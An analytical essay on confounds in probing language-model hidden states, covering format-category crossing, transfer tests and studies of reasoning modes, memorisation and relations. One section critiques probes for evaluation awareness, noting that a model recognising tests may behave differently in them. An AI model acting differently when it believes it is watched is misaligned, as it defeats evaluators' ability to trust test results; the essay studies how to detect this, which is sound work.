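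The control does not isolate what distinguishes states within the same response. Shuffling moves labels between questions, so it also breaks any link between the label and how easy a question is. A probe that recognised easy questions, whose states recover the answer more often, would still show selectivity. Response length can also remain a confound, because the control fixes a state's distance from the start of the response but not from the end. The hundredth token may be halfway through one response and nearly the last of another. Comparing recovering and failed states from the same response, at similar positions, would address both problems.

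### The dispute over reaction time

Todd and colleagues and Woolgar and colleagues disagreed about a similar variable, reaction time, in work on decoding rules from brain activity. Like response length, reaction time can differ between conditions because of an irrelevant feature of the task or because one condition requires more processing.

Todd and colleagues pointed out that averaging over participants, a standard safeguard against confounds, does not protect a classifier. Suppose one participant takes 600 milliseconds with rule A and 500 with rule B, while another has the opposite pattern. The average difference is zero, and so is the average effect of reaction time on brain activity. But a classifier trained separately on each participant can use the difference in either direction, so both accuracies and their average are above chance.

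Probing studies that train one probe per task and average the scores have the same weakness. Response length might rise with difficulty in one dataset and fall in another, as it did for the hardest questions in Su and colleagues' study. Responses to hard and easy questions could then have the same average length across all the datasets, even if every probe relied on length.

Controlling for reaction time removed Todd and colleagues' evidence of rules in the prefrontal cortex. Woolgar and colleagues accounted for reaction time in two ways in data from a different experiment, and both had a negligible effect on decoding.

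Both findings could be correct, since reaction time may have differed more between rules in one experiment than in the other. Woolgar and colleagues' result is easier to interpret, because decoding still worked after they accounted for reaction time. In the other experiment, where the result disappeared, decoding may have depended on an irrelevant difference in speed, or the regression may have introduced the negative bias that Snoek and colleagues described. Or one rule may have been harder for a given participant to apply. The slower responses would then be a consequence of the rule, and regressing out reaction time would remove information about it.

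## Building data in which format and category vary separately

Regression and matching deal with a confound after researchers have collected the data. In a crossed design, researchers build the data so that every category appears in every format, so a probe that reads only the format can't predict the category. Nobody seems to have done this yet for deduction, induction and abduction, but a March 2026 study crossed format with a different category. Its results show that crossing can expose one confound while another remains.

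### Why crossing breaks perfect confounding

The simplest crossed design has two categories and two formats, which makes four cells. For example, a researcher could collect 100 deductive and 100 abductive prompts in multiple-choice format, and the same numbers in open-ended format. Half of the prompts in each format are deductive, so knowing the format leaves the full one bit of uncertainty about the category. For formats $f$ and categories $y$, the best rule that uses only format has an accuracy of

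$$\sum_f P(f)\,\max_y P(y\mid f)$$

If every combination of format and category has the same number of prompts, predicting the category from the format alone gives 50% accuracy, which is chance. Accuracy rises if deductive prompts make up a larger share of some formats than others, so every format needs the same mix of categories.

Crossing format with category makes format useless for predicting the category, although the hidden states can still encode format and a probe trained to predict it may do so perfectly. Crossing also makes it safe to regress out format, because subtracting each format's average no longer removes the information about category.

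This design controls only for the features that the researcher crossed with category. If each of the four combinations of format and category comes from a different dataset, format no longer predicts the category, but the dataset still determines it exactly.

### A crossed test of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them. Researchers often look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, but these also differ in layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built four sets of prompts to test whether such probes detect the context or the layout.

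| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | First turns of MuTual dialogues | ShareGPT messages |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, ShareGPT is a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and MuTual is a benchmark for reasoning about dialogues. For the rewritten messages, a routing prompt first matched each ShareGPT message to MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or none of these, based on the reasoning it required. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then rewrote each matched message in the style of its benchmark. The MMLU-style instruction specified exactly four options, no sign of the correct answer and no mention of an evaluation.

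The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the raw ShareGPT messages. Devbunova corrected this by histogram matching, which means dividing the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drawing as many ShareGPT messages for each bin as it had questions. This left 1,076 prompts in each set.

DeepSeek-V3 sometimes leaked an answer into its rewritten questions, for instance by filling in an "Answer:" field. Before Devbunova removed these leaks, a probe trained in the usual way classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After the removal, it classified 94% to 95% of them that way, so the leaked answers had hidden part of the probe's reliance on layout.

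Each probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and unaltered ShareGPT messages, as in earlier studies. The four-cell probe was trained on all four sets, with 20% of the prompts held out for testing. The percentages below are the shares of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

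| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual first turns | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classifies by layout in every row. It misclassified between 94.3% and 94.6% of the rewritten messages as evaluation at all five layers that Devbunova reports. Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the ShareGPT messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure. The standard probe classified almost none of these as evaluation, so it responds to the rigid template and not to formal language.

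This is good evidence that the standard probe doesn't track where a prompt came from. It is weaker evidence about the model, because the rewriting may have changed more than the layout. A message that now ends in four lettered options looks like an exam question, so it would be reasonable for a model to classify it as a test. Conversely, the opening line of a MuTual dialogue, without the rest of the dialogue and its task, contains little evidence that it came from a test.

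### Four clusters and any label

Devbunova concludes that the second probe "successfully learns the underlying concept" once the training data separate format from context. But the probe's test prompts came from the same four sets as its training prompts, and each set has its own source or rewriting process. The probe could score just as well by learning to recognise the four sets.

A linear probe can do this whenever the centres of the four clusters are in general position, meaning that they don't all lie in one plane. Call the centres $\mathbf{c}_1,\dots,\mathbf{c}_4$ and choose any target score $t_i$ for each. The equations

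$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}_i + b = t_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,4$$

then always have a solution, so some linear probe gives a positive score to any two clusters and a negative score to the other two. Four points in a space of thousands of dimensions will almost never lie exactly in a plane. The clusters also have to be compact compared with the distances between them, which is plausible given how easily probes separate datasets.

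A hypothetical model that does not represent evaluation can reproduce the pattern in Devbunova's results. Its hidden states have three entries, which record benchmark layout, DeepSeek-V3's style and the style of a MuTual dialogue.

| Prompts | Layout | DeepSeek-V3 style | MuTual style | Standard score | Four-cell score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MuTual first turns | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
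| ShareGPT messages | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A positive score means evaluation. The standard probe's training data contains no difference in the two style entries, so the probe uses layout and computes $2\times\text{layout}-1$. The four-cell probe can use $2\times\text{layout} - 2\times\text{DeepSeek} + 2\times\text{MuTual} - 1$, which labels every prompt as intended.

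Prompt length could also have helped the real probe, because the evaluation prompts tend to be shorter than the deployment prompts in both formats. Devbunova matched length only between the benchmark questions and the unaltered ShareGPT messages. The MuTual first turns are shorter than those messages, and the rewritten messages are slightly longer than the benchmark questions.

A simple check on the existing data would be to train a probe on a meaningless split, with benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages on one side and the other two sets on the other. If the centres of the four sets formed a parallelogram, with the same step from deployment to evaluation in both formats, no linear probe could learn this split from the centres. Opposite corners of a parallelogram have equal sums, so the probe's scores for the two centres on each side of the split would add up to the same total, and it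 couldn't score one pair positive and the other negative. If a probe learned the meaningless split as well as the meaningful one, its success on the meaningful one would be little evidence of evaluation awareness. Devbunova doesn't report this check.

Neuroscientists use a similar check, testing whether a classifier trained on some conditions works on others. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, recorded neurons in two monkeys during a task with eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. In one monkey, a linear classifier could decode almost all 35 divisions while the cue was on the screen, including the rule the monkey had to follow. But a classifier trained to decode the rule in some conditions was at chance in the others. In the second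 monkey, which performed the task equally well, the classifier did generalise across conditions. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, also measured decoding and generalisation separately, for eight conditions in a rule-switching task given to language models.

A departure from the parallelogram doesn't mean that the model lacks the category. One can write each cell's centre as an overall average, a format effect, a category effect and an interaction:

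$$\mathbf{c}_{fy} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \boldsymbol{\alpha}_f + \boldsymbol{\beta}_y + \boldsymbol{\gamma}_{fy}$$

The centres form a parallelogram only if every interaction $\boldsymbol{\gamma}_{fy}$ is zero. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) similarly split the hidden states of words into an effect of the word, an effect of its class and an interaction between them. In all six language models, a classifier could recover the class from the interaction alone, with scores of up to 0.94 for part of speech and 0.84 for grammatical role. A model could likewise represent deduction partly in a way that differs between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts.

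### Prompts that would settle the question

New prompts can distinguish the two explanations if a probe that reads the context would label the prompts differently from a probe that has learned the four sets.

| New prompts | Label if the probe reads context | Label if it has learned the four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions reworded by DeepSeek-V3 in the same template | evaluation | deployment |
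| Multiple-choice questions that real users typed into a chatbot | deployment | evaluation |
| Opening lines of dialogues that belong to no benchmark | deployment | evaluation |

The reworded benchmark questions would be the easiest to produce, because Devbunova's rewriting prompts already exist. They would also fix the design, because both kinds of benchmark-format prompt would then have the same writer.

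Devbunova tested the probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two evaluation sets of harmful requests that test whether models refuse. Neither set was in the training data, and both probes classified all 920 prompts as deployment. Devbunova takes this as a reason not to use such probes as general safety monitors. It also counts against the claim that the four-cell probe learned the concept of evaluation. In the invented model above, a harmful request written as an ordinary message has zeros in all three entries, so both probes would classify it as deployment.

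The probe classified every opening line from MuTual as evaluation, although these lines look no more like a test than the harmful requests do. If the correct label depends on where a prompt came from, the probe misclassified 920 harmful requests. One defence is that these requests imitate real users, so a model might well take them for ordinary use. But if the label depends on what the model could infer from the text, the 100% on MuTual is hard to explain unless the probe detects the dataset itself.

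Devbunova acknowledges some of these limits. The paper describes the MuTual set as an approximation, notes that other sets also rely on proxies, and covers only linear probes on one model. It claims only that the usual training data can't isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. This narrower claim holds up well because it depends on the standard probe's failures rather than the four-cell probe's success.

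Keeping the task the same and changing only the stated context would avoid the need for separate sources. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt presented as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the paired prompts' hidden states to get a direction, which they used to score other prompts. At its best layer, the direction reached an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models.

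However, the test prompts came from WildChat, a set of real user conversations, and MASK, a benchmark for honesty, so source and layout could again explain the separation. The direction may also reflect the wording of the two framing sentences. In one model, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then fell to around chance, which looks more like the model responding to vocabulary than inferring something about the situation. A fully crossed version would put both framings before every prompt from both sources, then test the probe on framings with new wording.

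### One source for all reasoning modes

The equivalent dataset for reasoning modes has one source, one template, one option count and matched vocabulary, while the label varies from prompt to prompt. Peirce's original classification suggests a way to build one, since it describes the three modes as different arrangements of a rule, a case and a result. An invented example has the rule "All keys on this ring are brass", the case "This key is from this ring" and the result "This key is brass".

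| Mode | Given | To be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | rule and case | result |
| Inductive | case and result | rule |
| Abductive | rule and result | case |

The template could number the three sentences in random order and ask whether two of them support the remaining one, with "yes" and "no" as the options. Three sentences have six possible orders, and any of the three can be the remaining one, so each set of sentences gives 18 prompts, six per mode. All 18 contain the same words apart from the numbers in the final question, so a classifier based on word counts would be at chance, as would one that used only the order of the sentences or only the final question. To predict the mode, a classifier has to combine the number in the question with the kind of sentence it refers to.

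The researcher would also have to add unsupported conclusions at the same rate in each mode, because otherwise the correct answer might predict the mode. Even then, a successful probe would show only that the model had identified what kind of statement it was asked to support. A probe could score 100% by detecting that the statement is a general rule, regardless of how the model then assessed it.

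Several existing datasets meet some of these requirements:

- *LogiQA* (2020) sorted the 867 questions in its test set by hand into five types of reasoning, which are categorical, sufficient conditional, necessary conditional, disjunctive and conjunctive. They share a source and a layout, but all five are forms of deduction. Words such as "all", "only if" and "either" could also give away the type.
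- *LogicBench* (2024) poses questions about many different inference rules in the same four-option format, and also has a yes-or-no format. A researcher could therefore cross the inference rule with the format.
- *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) labels exam questions separately by reasoning type and by ten task formats. Some combinations are probably rare or missing, since a syllogism, for example, is normally deductive.
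- *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) has a dataset of abductive syllogisms intended for systematic comparison with deduction, but it doesn't cover induction.

LogiQA 2.0, which supplied the deductive prompts for Sahoo and colleagues, also comes in two formats. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) describes one as a passage with a question and four options, and the other as premises with a conclusion for the model to accept or reject. A probe trained to tell the two formats apart would show how strongly format alone separates prompts from one source, but not how that separation compares with the one produced by a difference in reasoning mode.

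Synthetic questions offer more control. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* generates questions, set in fictional worlds, that require both induction and abduction. The existing questions therefore can't serve as examples of either mode alone, but the generator can produce any inductive or abductive question that first-order logic can express. A researcher could use it to write separate inductive and abductive questions.

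As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a probe that separates deduction, induction and abduction within a single dataset. Sahoo and colleagues list probing LogiQA's subtypes as future work. Behavioural research has a similar gap. *Wiring the 'Why'* found few controlled comparisons of the same model across reasoning types, because most benchmarks cover only one.

The closest existing example may be *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which trained a probe on GSM8K to predict whether a reasoning step used addition, subtraction or multiplication. All the steps came from solutions to the same kind of problem, so the source could not predict the label. But the probe read the hidden state at the end of each step, after the model had written the calculation, and could have succeeded by detecting a plus or multiplication sign. Even when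 a single dataset removes differences between sources, the text can still contain the cues that define the label.

### When the format changes the task

Crossed designs assume that a prompt keeps its category when its format changes. This is doubtful when the change adds or removes answer options, because models can use the options to work out the answer. If they do, a four-option question and its open-ended version may call for different kinds of reasoning.

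Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the scores of 27 language models on the same questions with and without answer options. The questions came from 15 benchmarks, and they used only those whose answers they could grade automatically in both formats. All models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning.

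Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores. A model that answers 60% of open-ended questions correctly would reach 70% by guessing on the rest with four options. Raman and colleagues added this expected gain to the open-ended scores, and nearly every model still did better with the options in view. When reasoning models were right with options but wrong without them, they had worked out an answer and then picked the closest option only about 23% of the time. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to open-ended performance when the models did all their reasoning before seeing the options, which suggests that the options affect the reasoning itself.

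Most of the 27 models tested beat random guessing when they saw the answer options without the question, and ARC was among the three benchmarks where this worked best. Sahoo and colleagues took the prompts they labelled inductive from ARC. Their model, Qwen3-14B, was one of the 27, although they ran it with its thinking mode off.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer choices, and GPT-5 still reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then classified 180 written reasoning traces from three of the models to see how they chose answers. In some traces, the model relied on superficial cues, such as picking the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled relevant facts, eliminated implausible options or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right answer,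 its guess matched the original question in 83% of cases, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer.

Balepur and colleagues compare guessing the question to abduction, because the model looks for a plausible explanation of the options it sees. An ARC item labelled inductive could therefore elicit something closer to abduction because of its format. However, these traces come from an artificial task with no question, and Balepur and colleagues treat them as soft evidence because a written trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

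The same problem would affect any attempt to match αNLI to the other benchmarks. With four explanations instead of two, the model might eliminate the weak ones first, so adding two options to remove a confound could change the category that the probe is supposed to detect. With no options, the model would have to come up with its own explanation, which is arguably the closest of these versions to abduction as people use it in everyday life.

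This objection isn't enough to defend the probe on the three pooled benchmarks. LogiQA and ARC both have four options, yet the probe separated them almost perfectly. Even where option count affects how a model reasons, a probe at the last prompt token may detect the list of options without detecting its effect on the reasoning. The objection does limit which features researchers can safely cross with category. Changing the option labels from letters to numbers, or moving the question before the passage, probably leaves the reasoning much the same, but adding or removing options may change it.

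Researchers can avoid the problem by using the same options format for every category, as in the example with the keys, though the result then applies only to that format. They could also measure the effect of format by giving a model the same αNLI stories with two options, four options and none. If the model made different kinds of errors in each version, the category label would have to apply to the story and format together, because the story alone would not determine how the model reasons.

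## Testing the probe on other formats and datasets

A transfer test trains a probe on one dataset or format and tests it on another without retraining. Unlike cross-validation, it uses test items collected in a different way from the training items. For example, Devbunova tested the standard probe for evaluation awareness on rewritten chat messages and found that it followed layout. For reasoning modes, a researcher could train on the three benchmarks that Sahoo and colleagues pooled and test on three others with the same labels. A probe that had learned the original benchmarks' layouts should then fail, unless the new benchmarks share those layouts.

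### What success and failure can mean

A probe can pass a transfer test by using a confound that both datasets share. If the new deductive benchmark also had four options and the new abductive one had two, a probe that reads option count would transfer perfectly.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's eventual answer would be correct, and found that it transferred well between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of much harder mathematics problems. The paper suggests that the probe captures general properties of the hidden state rather than surface cues specific to one dataset. But the two datasets may share surface cues, since both contain mathematics problems, and in either one a long response or an unusual problem may indicate that the answer will be wrong.

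Probes can predict response length on datasets they weren't trained on. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), probes predicted how many tokens a model still had to write. Those trained on natural-language datasets beat the best constant guess in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets, while those trained on synthetic tasks did so in only 2 of 28. A probe that relies on length could therefore pass or fail a transfer test depending on which dataset it was trained on.

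Sometimes a probe's design keeps the format fixed. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on MMLU to predict answers and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy was 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS, compared with 25% by chance. The probes could transfer because both datasets have four answer choices, so the result is evidence of transfer to new questions but not to a new format.

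Low accuracy in a new format can also have several causes. One is that the format shifts the hidden states but leaves the categories separable. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 for deductive prompts and −1 for abductive ones in the training format, but 4 and 2 in the new format. A probe that labels every positive value deductive has an accuracy of 50% in the new format, even though its AUROC is still 1. Reporting both measures would reveal the shift. If the categories are equally common in both formats, subtracting each format's average hidden state would remove it.

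A probe can also fail because it learned to rely on the wrong part of the hidden state. In this invented example, one entry represents the category in every format, and another represents it more strongly but only in multiple-choice prompts. Both entries have random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Shared entry | Multiple-choice entry |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive, multiple choice | 1 | 3 |
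| Abductive, multiple choice | −1 | −3 |
| Deductive, open-ended | 1 | 0 |
| Abductive, open-ended | −1 | 0 |

A probe trained on the multiple-choice prompts gives the second entry three times the weight of the first and gets 99.9% of them right. On open-ended prompts, the second entry contributes only noise, and accuracy falls to 62%. A probe that used only the first entry, which both formats share, would score 84% in both. The transfer test would make the shared representation look much weaker than it is, because the training data did not favor the shared entry over the second.

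*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) found that linear probes were accurate on their training dataset but much less accurate on others, and concluded that they learn features specific to a task, such as word patterns. That may be right, but a shift between datasets or a badly weighted probe could cause the same drop in accuracy.

Running the same transfer test on several models can help explain why a probe transfers. Kazei transferred probes for answer correctness between three sets of factual questions. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept 81% of its lead over a baseline that always gives the more common label, while the leads for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B collapsed. If Llama's probe had succeeded only by using features that make a question hard for any model, the other two probes should have transferred as well, since the questions were the same.

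### A single direction for reasoning and recall

The best-known claim of transfer for a computational category comes from Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They argue that one direction in the hidden states separates questions that need reasoning from questions that need memory. If $\mathcal{D}_R$ and $\mathcal{D}_M$ are the two collections of questions and $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the hidden state at the last token of question $x$, the direction at a given layer is the difference between the two averages:

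$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_R|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_R}\mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_M|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_M}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

Much of the data came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of over 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, with ten options each. GPT-4o scored every question from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning). Questions above 0.5 went into the reasoning collection and the rest into the memory collection. Hong and colleagues put each of four other datasets entirely in one collection or the other.

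| | Reasoning | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | MMLU-Pro, score above 0.5 | MMLU-Pro, score of 0.5 or less; humanities questions from C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark |
| Open-ended | GSM8K; MGSM, its translation into ten languages | PopQA |

Hong and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In plots of the hidden states from the four base models, the same direction separated reasoning from memory in all six datasets. They argue that the direction does not reflect superficial word patterns, because it holds across multiple-choice and open-ended questions, different subjects and different languages. They also report that steering along it changes accuracy.

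This design is much better than using one dataset per category, because it crosses category with format and MMLU-Pro supplies questions in both categories. However, the results across datasets do not quite test transfer, because all six datasets, as Hong and colleagues describe the method, belong to the collections that define the direction. A stricter test would compute the direction from MMLU-Pro alone and use it to classify questions from GSM8K and PopQA.

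### What the judge was told to look for

A probe could pass even a strict test because of a shared confound, most likely the presence of numbers in the question. Every reasoning dataset outside MMLU-Pro is mathematical, while few PopQA questions are likely to contain numbers.

Within MMLU-Pro, the scoring instructions for GPT-4o introduce the same confound. They add 0.5 if a question contains numerical values or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for a unit conversion. They subtract 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks. A question with numbers and one calculation step therefore gets 0.8, which puts it on the reasoning side. The instructions also set the score to 0 for factual recall and for inference from humanities knowledge. In one worked example, a legal question about a landlord's liability for an injury requires multi-step reasoning, according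 to the example's analysis, but gets 0.35 because it belongs to the humanities, so a question like this ends up in the memory collection.

The definition of the category therefore includes subject and numerals. This weakens the argument from different subjects, because a history question probably has to involve dates or quantities to score above 0.5. Length may also differ, since a calculation problem has to state its quantities. Hong and colleagues don't report a baseline for any of these features, and Nabi found that length and word counts nearly separate reasoning from recall in similar datasets. Hong and colleagues could test for these confounds by checking whether the direction still predicts the score among questions without numerals, and within a single subject.

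Hong and colleagues also compared each MMLU-Pro question's score with its position along the direction, which is the projection of $\mathbf{h}(x)$ onto $\mathbf{r}$. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings, was 0.840 for the base version of LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 for Mistral-7B. They interpret this as a spectrum from memory to reasoning. But two separate clusters would also produce a high correlation. If the direction perfectly separated the two collections but ranked the questions at random within each, and no two questions had the same score, the expected correlation would be

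$$\rho = 3p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of questions in the memory collection. For collections of equal size this is 0.75, and tied scores would raise it. The direction probably doesn't separate the collections perfectly, so some of the correlation may well come from finer differences. The figures alone don't establish a spectrum, though.

A high correlation shows that the hidden states carry much of the information GPT-4o used. It can't show that the model answers some questions by reasoning and others from memory, because GPT-4o was given only the text of the question and its options. Its score for each question is the same for all eight models, regardless of how each model processes the question.

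Giving each question one label for all models conflicts with Hong and colleagues' definition of memorisation, which is poor performance on altered versions of familiar problems. By that definition, one model may need to reason through a question that another can answer from memory because it saw the question in training. Hong and colleagues suspect that their models had seen GSM8K and answered some of it from memory, yet they label all GSM8K questions as reasoning. A second judge or a panel of people could confirm that the labels are consistent, but those labels still wouldn't account for what each model had seen.

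Labels based on a model's behaviour would fit the definition better. GSM-Symbolic, which Hong and colleagues use in their steering experiments, has 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with the numbers and other details changed. A researcher could label a problem "memory" if the model solves the original but fails on most of the altered versions, and "reasoning" if it solves them all. Every item would then be a word problem in the same layout, and the judge's bias toward numerals would no longer affect the label.

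### Seven relations in three formats

A probe that fails on a new format may be reading one of several representations, as in the invented example with two entries. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found such a case in real models in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They used seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, present and past tense, and singular and plural. Each prompt gave a few examples of one relation and then a new word for the model to complete. The prompts came in three formats (open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English), with 50 prompts per relation in each format. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

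Opiełka and colleagues studied attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one. A large model has thousands of them, and each adds its output to the hidden state. To find the heads that drive the model's answers, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the relation. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest average effect.

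They also used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to look for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. The method computes the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for each pair of prompts, which is 1 if the outputs point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal. It then correlates these similarities with a matrix that has a 1 for every pair of prompts with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. A separate matrix marks the pairs with the same question type, open-ended or multiple choice. The table shows the calculation for four prompts and two invented heads.

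| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Same format | Similarity, head A | Similarity, head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple choice | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Synonym open-ended, synonym multiple choice | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open-ended, synonym open-ended | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple choice, synonym multiple choice | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open-ended, synonym multiple choice | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
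| Antonym multiple choice, synonym open-ended | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Head A has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the relation matrix and −0.5 with the format matrix, and head B has the reverse. Opiełka and colleagues ranked the real heads by their correlation with the relation matrix and summed the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to form a concept vector.

Function vectors depended heavily on format. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. In the larger Llama model, vectors from the same format had an average similarity of 0.90 even when the relations differed. The vectors still clustered by format when multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter, so the kind of answer alone did not explain the clustering. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation in all three formats, although they kept some information about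 format.

The function vectors still contained the relation. Three heads in the larger Llama model were among the ten most influential in every format, and within the multiple-choice prompts their outputs clustered by relation. But the directions were nearly orthogonal to those for open-ended prompts, so a linear probe trained on these heads in one format would probably fail in the other. The concept vectors show that the model has a general representation of "antonym", but someone who looked only at these heads might conclude that it has none.

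Few heads appear near the top of both rankings, so the two rankings favour different heads. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the overlap expected between two random sets of 100 heads, calculated from the number of heads in each model.

| Model | Shared heads, top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 100, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
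| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the two sets of heads are largely distinct. This holds for the top few heads, which they used to build the vectors. Among the top 100, the overlap is about three to seven times the chance level, so the two properties are related, perhaps partly because both kinds of head occur in similar layers.

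Shared vocabulary could also improve the concept vectors' results. For example, prompts about singular and plural contain plural nouns in every format, so a head that detected plural nouns would match the relation matrix fairly well. The French and Spanish prompts make it harder for a head to match the matrix this way, but not impossible.

Researchers do not always find a general representation. In an earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) defined a representation $f$ as invariant if $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for every change $t$ that preserves the concept, such as a change of language or layout. They found heads that came close to this for "antonym" and "category", but none for "previous" and "next". For those two concepts, the heads' outputs grouped by familiar lists, such as the weekdays, or by whether the prompt used words or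 letters. The models may still represent both concepts, because the method examines heads one at a time and may miss a representation spread over several.

If a probe for deduction trained on multiple-choice prompts failed on open-ended ones, that would be evidence that its direction is not a general marker of deduction, but the model could still have one. To argue that it has none, a researcher would at least have to train a probe on several formats at once and test it on a format left out of training.

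### Language proficiency and grammaticality

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* used this leave-one-out design. It drew on 6,049 texts by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. Each text was labeled with a proficiency level from beginner to advanced, which probes predicted from the hidden states of seven embedding models. Some tests held out a random fifth of the texts, while others held out one whole collection at a time.

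The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each error by the square of its distance from the correct level. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

| | Random texts held out | Whole collection held out |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
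| Probes' lead | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The average fell by about 35%, and the lead over the baseline shrank by more than two thirds. Essay length and similar features could explain most of the performance that transferred, since better writers tend to write longer texts in any language.

The paper attributes the drop to features of the individual collections, which do differ in level. The Italian collection has almost no texts above the middle level, and one of the English collections has almost none below it. If the five levels are numbered 1 to 5, the collection a text comes from explains about 17% of the variation in level, based on the published totals. A probe could improve its score somewhat by recognising the collection, but not enough to explain the whole score.

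Part of the drop may come from differences in how the collections assigned levels, rather than from the probes. In one collection, 37 judges compared pairs of essays to produce the levels, while another used the level of the student's course. A probe that measured proficiency perfectly by one standard would still make errors by the other. A rank correlation within each held-out collection would show whether the probes ordered the essays correctly but placed the boundaries between levels wrongly.

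Li and Kim (2026) had more success with grammaticality in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, which tested 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. Their probe uses a difference between averages, like Hong and colleagues' direction. The sentences came in pairs that differ as little as possible, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The grammatical and ungrammatical sentences therefore come from the same source and have nearly the same length and vocabulary.

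Li and Kim trained a probe on each of 40 datasets, which cover different kinds of error, and tested it on all 40. They counted a test as a success if accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels, by at least five points. With hidden states from the end of the sentence, the success rate ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out tests on the same kind of error lowered the rate by only 2.2 points on average. A cue for one kind of error, such as a verb ending, should not help detect an error in word order, so a single surface feature can't easily explain broad transfer.

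They then checked several alternatives:

- **Position.** Probes on the word just before the error found no signal, as they should if they detect the error itself.
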